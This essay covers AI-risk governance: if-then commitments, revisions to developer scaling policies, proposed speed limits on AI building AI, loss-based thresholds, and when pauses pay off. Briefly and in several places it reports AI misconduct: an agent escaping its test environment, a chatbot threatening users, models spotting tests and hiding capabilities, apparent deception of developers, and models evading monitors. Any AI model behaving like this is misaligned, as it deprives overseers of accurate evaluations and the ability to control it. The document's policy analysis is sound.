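Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a century at about 1 in 10. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave it 0.38 percent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject all such figures because nobody has past data to check them against.

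With 8 billion people alive, a 3 percent chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38 percent chance means about 30 million. Both are large enough to justify expensive precautions, but we can't tell from these figures which precautions would work.

### If-then commitments

Karnofsky set out a way to act without first settling the probability in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place. If they aren't ready, the developer delays the model's release or further development. Regulators could also impose such a rule. It is a form of conditional escalation with five parts:

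| Part | Karnofsky's main example |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction |
| Test | Exercises that resemble parts of the work, or are easier |
| Trigger | Results suggesting that the model is close to having the capability |
| Response | Reliably block such advice and protect the weights from theft, or else don't release or even store the model |
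| Enforcer | The company itself, or a regulator |

The ideal test of whether a model helps novices build a biological weapon would give them a laboratory, let half of them use the model, and compare the results, but nobody can run that experiment safely. Researchers can come closer by having people do similar work with a harmless germ, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests are much simpler, such as exam questions in biology. These are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it, because a model that does badly on them probably couldn't replace an expert adviser, but one that does well might still be useless in a laboratory.

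The arrangement appeals to people who disagree about the risk. Someone who expects the capability next year gets safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the commitment to require little beyond the tests. But they still have to agree on what counts as the capability and what should happen when it appears. They can agree on this most easily while the response seems far off, but it only becomes clear later whether the commitment will hold.

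### Commitments that developers weakened

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out a series of safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind.

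Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, dropped that promise. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The new policy instead relies on a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. It also separates the company's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans.

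Karnofsky led the rewriting of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says that he had pushed for the change for about a year and that some of the old requirements were distorting Anthropic's safety work. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if other developers did not. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him to treat the policy as an explicit commitment and hold the company to it. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no laboratory's safety promises can be trusted.

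Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still has some effect. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, reports that Anthropic activated part of the policy in November. The current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), also has an appendix of commitments that relate to competitors.

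Other developers' frameworks also take rivals' conduct into account. In 2024 OpenAI's Preparedness Framework barred the company from releasing a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and from developing one further if the risk remained "critical". Since an April 2025 revision, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, provided for pausing development but left safeguards to be chosen case by case. Its 2025 revision recommended a security level for each dangerous capability, while noting that one company's security achieves much less if the rest of the field doesn't follow.

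Koh and Sanguanmoo's concept of time consistency helps explain the retreat. A policy is time-consistent if its author would still have reason to follow it later, whatever happened in the meantime. Their adaptive cap is time-consistent because at each stage it is the limit the regulator would choose anyway. A company's promise to stop regardless of its rivals is different because it is easy to keep while the danger is far off, but keeping it later could mean losing customers, staff and influence to companies that made no such promise. Their model has only one firm, so it doesn't show how to solve this problem. The usual solution is a rule that binds every firm.

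### The proposals of late 2026

On November 30, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published separate plans for conditional limits on frontier AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, "speed limits" on AI that improves AI, and broader control over the pace of development.

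The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps build a better one. The law would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment.

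If each model took 90 days to build with its predecessor's help, a developer would produce about four generations a year. Adding a 75-day wait to each generation would cut this to 2.2, and a 14-day wait would cut it to 3.5. The effect of the 75-day wait grows as AI speeds up the work. If AI could build its successor in ten days, the developer could produce 36 generations a year without a wait but only about four with it. A fixed wait limits the number of generations a year, but not how much more capable each one is than the last.

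In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead argue for limiting how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman don't specify where this limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

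The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further than either plan but has not become law. Reason magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

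| Proposal | Trigger | Response | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's speed limit | A much stronger model is ready | Wait 60 to 90 days before it helps build the next | Federal government |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | A model would pass an agreed level | Stop until safeguards are adequate | Not specified |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | A system is superintelligent or has precursor traits | Ban it | Federal government |

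### Perplexity as a speedometer

An agreed limit needs a measure that every developer can use. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as the measure a week before Altman and Brockman's post. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

Developers train a large language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and receives rewards for doing them well. Perplexity is a score for the first stage. If the model assigned probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the pieces of text that actually came next, then

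perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gave the first piece of a text a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.125. The product is 0.0625 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely continuations each time. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers often report its natural logarithm, called pretraining loss, which is about 1.39 here.

Benchmark tests of AI ability often stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, but pretraining loss has kept falling as models have improved. A limit on loss would also account for better training methods, which a limit on computing power alone would miss. One researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) prefers loss to computing power for that reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

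Four days after Altman and Brockman's post, Anthropic's chief science officer replied. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed shared measures, but identified three drawbacks to a limit based on loss. The most basic is that it ignores everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models:

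| Model | Pretraining loss | General capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also warns that developers could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as good. A limit on pretraining would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely than pretraining to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

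A common limit on loss would also be hard to apply in practice. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Developers would need a shared set of test documents, which they would have to keep out of their training data.

Kaplan would track three things besides loss: how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are more closely related to the danger than loss is, but harder to measure. A developer could also make its model do badly on a capability test on purpose. Using several measures makes cheating harder, provided that exceeding the limit on any one of them triggers the response.

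### Who would hold developers to a limit

Voluntary limits depend on the companies they restrict. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a test environment, and said the pause had "a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a developer can stop, but OpenAI also decided when it was safe to start again.

Outside evaluators could make such decisions easier to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, several companies also pledged to work with independent evaluators. An evaluator with this access can find out that a company has passed a trigger, but forcing the company to respond requires a contract or a law.

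Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a related concern about Amodei's first essay in September. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the company that is winning proposes it. People outside Anthropic received the plan coolly, according to Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*.

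Whether the objection applies, and how strongly, depends on the rule. If every AI company had to pay for evaluators and audits, the cost would be hardest for small firms to bear. A waiting period for only the most capable models mainly slows the leaders and gives others time to catch up. But a cap on capability could protect the leading company's position if that company reached the cap first and then sold the best model anyone was allowed to build.

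### Is a pause the reversible option?

Supporters of a pause can appeal to option value, because a government can lift a pause if the danger proves exaggerated but can't undo a catastrophe. A restriction that is easy to lift needs less evidence to justify it, by the same reasoning that applies to irreversible sunk costs.

But lifting a pause won't bring back people who died of a disease that AI could have cured sooner. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose the next generations of AI would prevent one in twenty of these deaths, and a one-year pause would delay that benefit by a year. The pause would then lead to 3 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Counting only people alive today, the pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 3 million divided by 8 billion, or about 1 in 2,700.

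For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 3 percent, the pause would have to remove about one-eightieth of that risk to be worthwhile. At 0.38 percent, it would have to remove about a tenth. A 75-day wait would need to lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 13,000. If AI would prevent half of all deaths, each requirement would be ten times higher. Giving weight to future generations, as Ord and Bostrom do, would make the requirements much lower. So the two sides can agree about the value of a life and still disagree about a pause, because its value depends on how much risk it would remove.

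A pause by one developer may not reduce the risk if rivals continue. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Suppose the leading developer's system would carry a 4 percent risk of catastrophe, which a year of safety work would cut to 2 percent, while a careless rival's system would carry a 10 percent risk. If pausing for that year gave the rival a 30 percent chance of finishing first, the overall risk would be 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 percent, compared with 4 percent without a pause. The pause reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of finishing first is below 25 percent. An agreement that also stopped the rival would cut the risk to 2 percent or less.

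A lost lead is hard to recover, so a company or country that pauses alone may be making an irreversible choice. This is a reason to prefer joint limits, and it also explains why Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter than the one it wants the law to require.

Restrictions can also outlast their reasons, as the American ban on cyclamate has. A wait of 60 to 90 days avoids this problem by ending automatically. Congress would have to act again to lift an open-ended ban, perhaps against opposition from new agencies and interest groups that had come to depend on it.

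Lifting a pause can be dangerous too. Lorica, following Kaplan, points out that developers could spend the pause finding better ways to train models. If training methods became twice as efficient each year, the first model trained after a two-year pause could improve as much as if its developer had quadrupled the computing power. To lift the pause safely, a government would have to let development resume in stages.

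### What a pause could teach

Using AI reveals many things that waiting doesn't, such as how criminals misuse it and how workers come to depend on it. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay, however, assumes that evidence of harm arrives whether or not people use the technology. Use is a poor way to learn about loss of control, because warnings such as agents escaping their test environments may not always come before the final failure.

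During a pause, researchers could study existing models more closely. They could look for hidden goals, develop better ways to monitor a model's reasoning, and train models with known faults to see whether their tests detect them. Companies could make their weights harder to steal. None of this requires a more powerful model, and widespread use wouldn't do it automatically. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that harms may become harder to reduce as a technology grows, which makes doing this work early more valuable.

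But a pause that begins before training leaves researchers not knowing what the next model can do. Amodei's wait begins once the new model exists, so researchers can use the time to test it before it helps build another. As with delaying a release, the tests add option value only if bad results can prolong the wait.

### How much evidence a trigger should require

Many opponents of early limits want proof of danger first. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California AI safety bill in 2024, he called for an approach based on empirical evidence. That year, 17 researchers argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of the risks before adopting policies that involve major commitments.

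Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such a standard systematically neglects some risks because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Harms that are hard to measure produce less evidence than harms that are easy to measure. Unprecedented disasters produce none until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Much of the research also comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they fund. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with those of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used uncertainty to delay regulation for years.

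The history shows that people can abuse the demand for evidence, but not that every such demand is an abuse. Triggers that require little evidence have drawbacks too. Suppose 20 out of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a sensitive trigger catches 90 percent of them but wrongly stops 10 percent of safe models, while a strict trigger catches 60 percent and wrongly stops 1 percent.

| Trigger | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Share of stops without cause |
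|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 18 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 84% |
| Strict | 12 of 20 | About 10 of 980 | 45% |

The sensitive trigger stops six additional dangerous models but also causes 88 additional unnecessary stops. It is the better choice if letting a dangerous model through does more than about 15 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. This is easily true when the model could cause a catastrophe and the stop lasts 75 days, but it may not be true when the stop is a permanent ban and the model might only have helped some people commit fraud.

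So a mild response can rest on weaker evidence than a severe one. Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They recommend starting with process rules that produce evidence, such as registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. This partly answers the demand for proof, because a government that requires incident reports will later know more about whether to require anything else. The 17 researchers also favoured better reporting and testing, so the two sides disagree less about gathering evidence than about what regulators should require and when.

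### When a trigger fails

A trigger works only if it goes off before the danger arrives, so developers leave a buffer. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required tests at least once for every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also accounts for better methods. It aimed to set the warning level at about one-sixth of the effective computing power at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below the warning level could then grow fourfold before its next test and still be short of the danger point.

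The buffer has to be larger than the biggest jump between tests, and jumps are hard to predict. From GPT-4o to o1, OpenAI's models gained 15.5 points on the capability score while their pretraining loss hardly changed, so a trigger based on loss would have missed the gain. If a test threshold of 150 points was meant to warn of danger at 160, a model at 149 would pass, and a successor with the same gain would reach 164.5 before anyone tested it. Testing during training, and again after any new training method, reduces this risk.

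Tests can also miss a capability that a model already has. The model may do better with different instructions, more tools or further training, so Karnofsky recommends that skilled testers try hard to get its best performance. That may not be enough if the model recognises the test and hides what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists awareness of tests, undetected abilities and abilities that change suddenly with scale among its limitations. It assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, and concludes that the company is likely to prevent catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. The report considers it very unlikely that a model would have severe, hidden misalignment affecting everything it does, but concludes that the company is only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe in that case.

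Adding tests helps less if they share a weakness. Three independent tests that each miss a danger 20 percent of the time would all miss it in 0.8 percent of cases. If all three fail for the same reason, such as the model detecting that it is being tested, they would all miss it in 20 percent of cases.

Finally, people may see that a model has passed a trigger and carry on. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that if people had written commitments in 2020, they would have promised to pause at things AI has since done or nearly done, such as appearing to deceive its developers. Those triggers might have been poor ones, since some deceptive behaviour in tests has turned out to be survivable. But a developer can say this about any trigger it has just passed, so someone without a stake in continuing should decide whether to move the trigger, and publish the reasons.

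A limit can instead stop development unless the developer shows that people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman's first threshold works this way. It doesn't depend on finding a dangerous capability in time, and missing evidence leads to a delay rather than a release. It still depends on the monitoring test, which a model good enough at evading monitors could pass.
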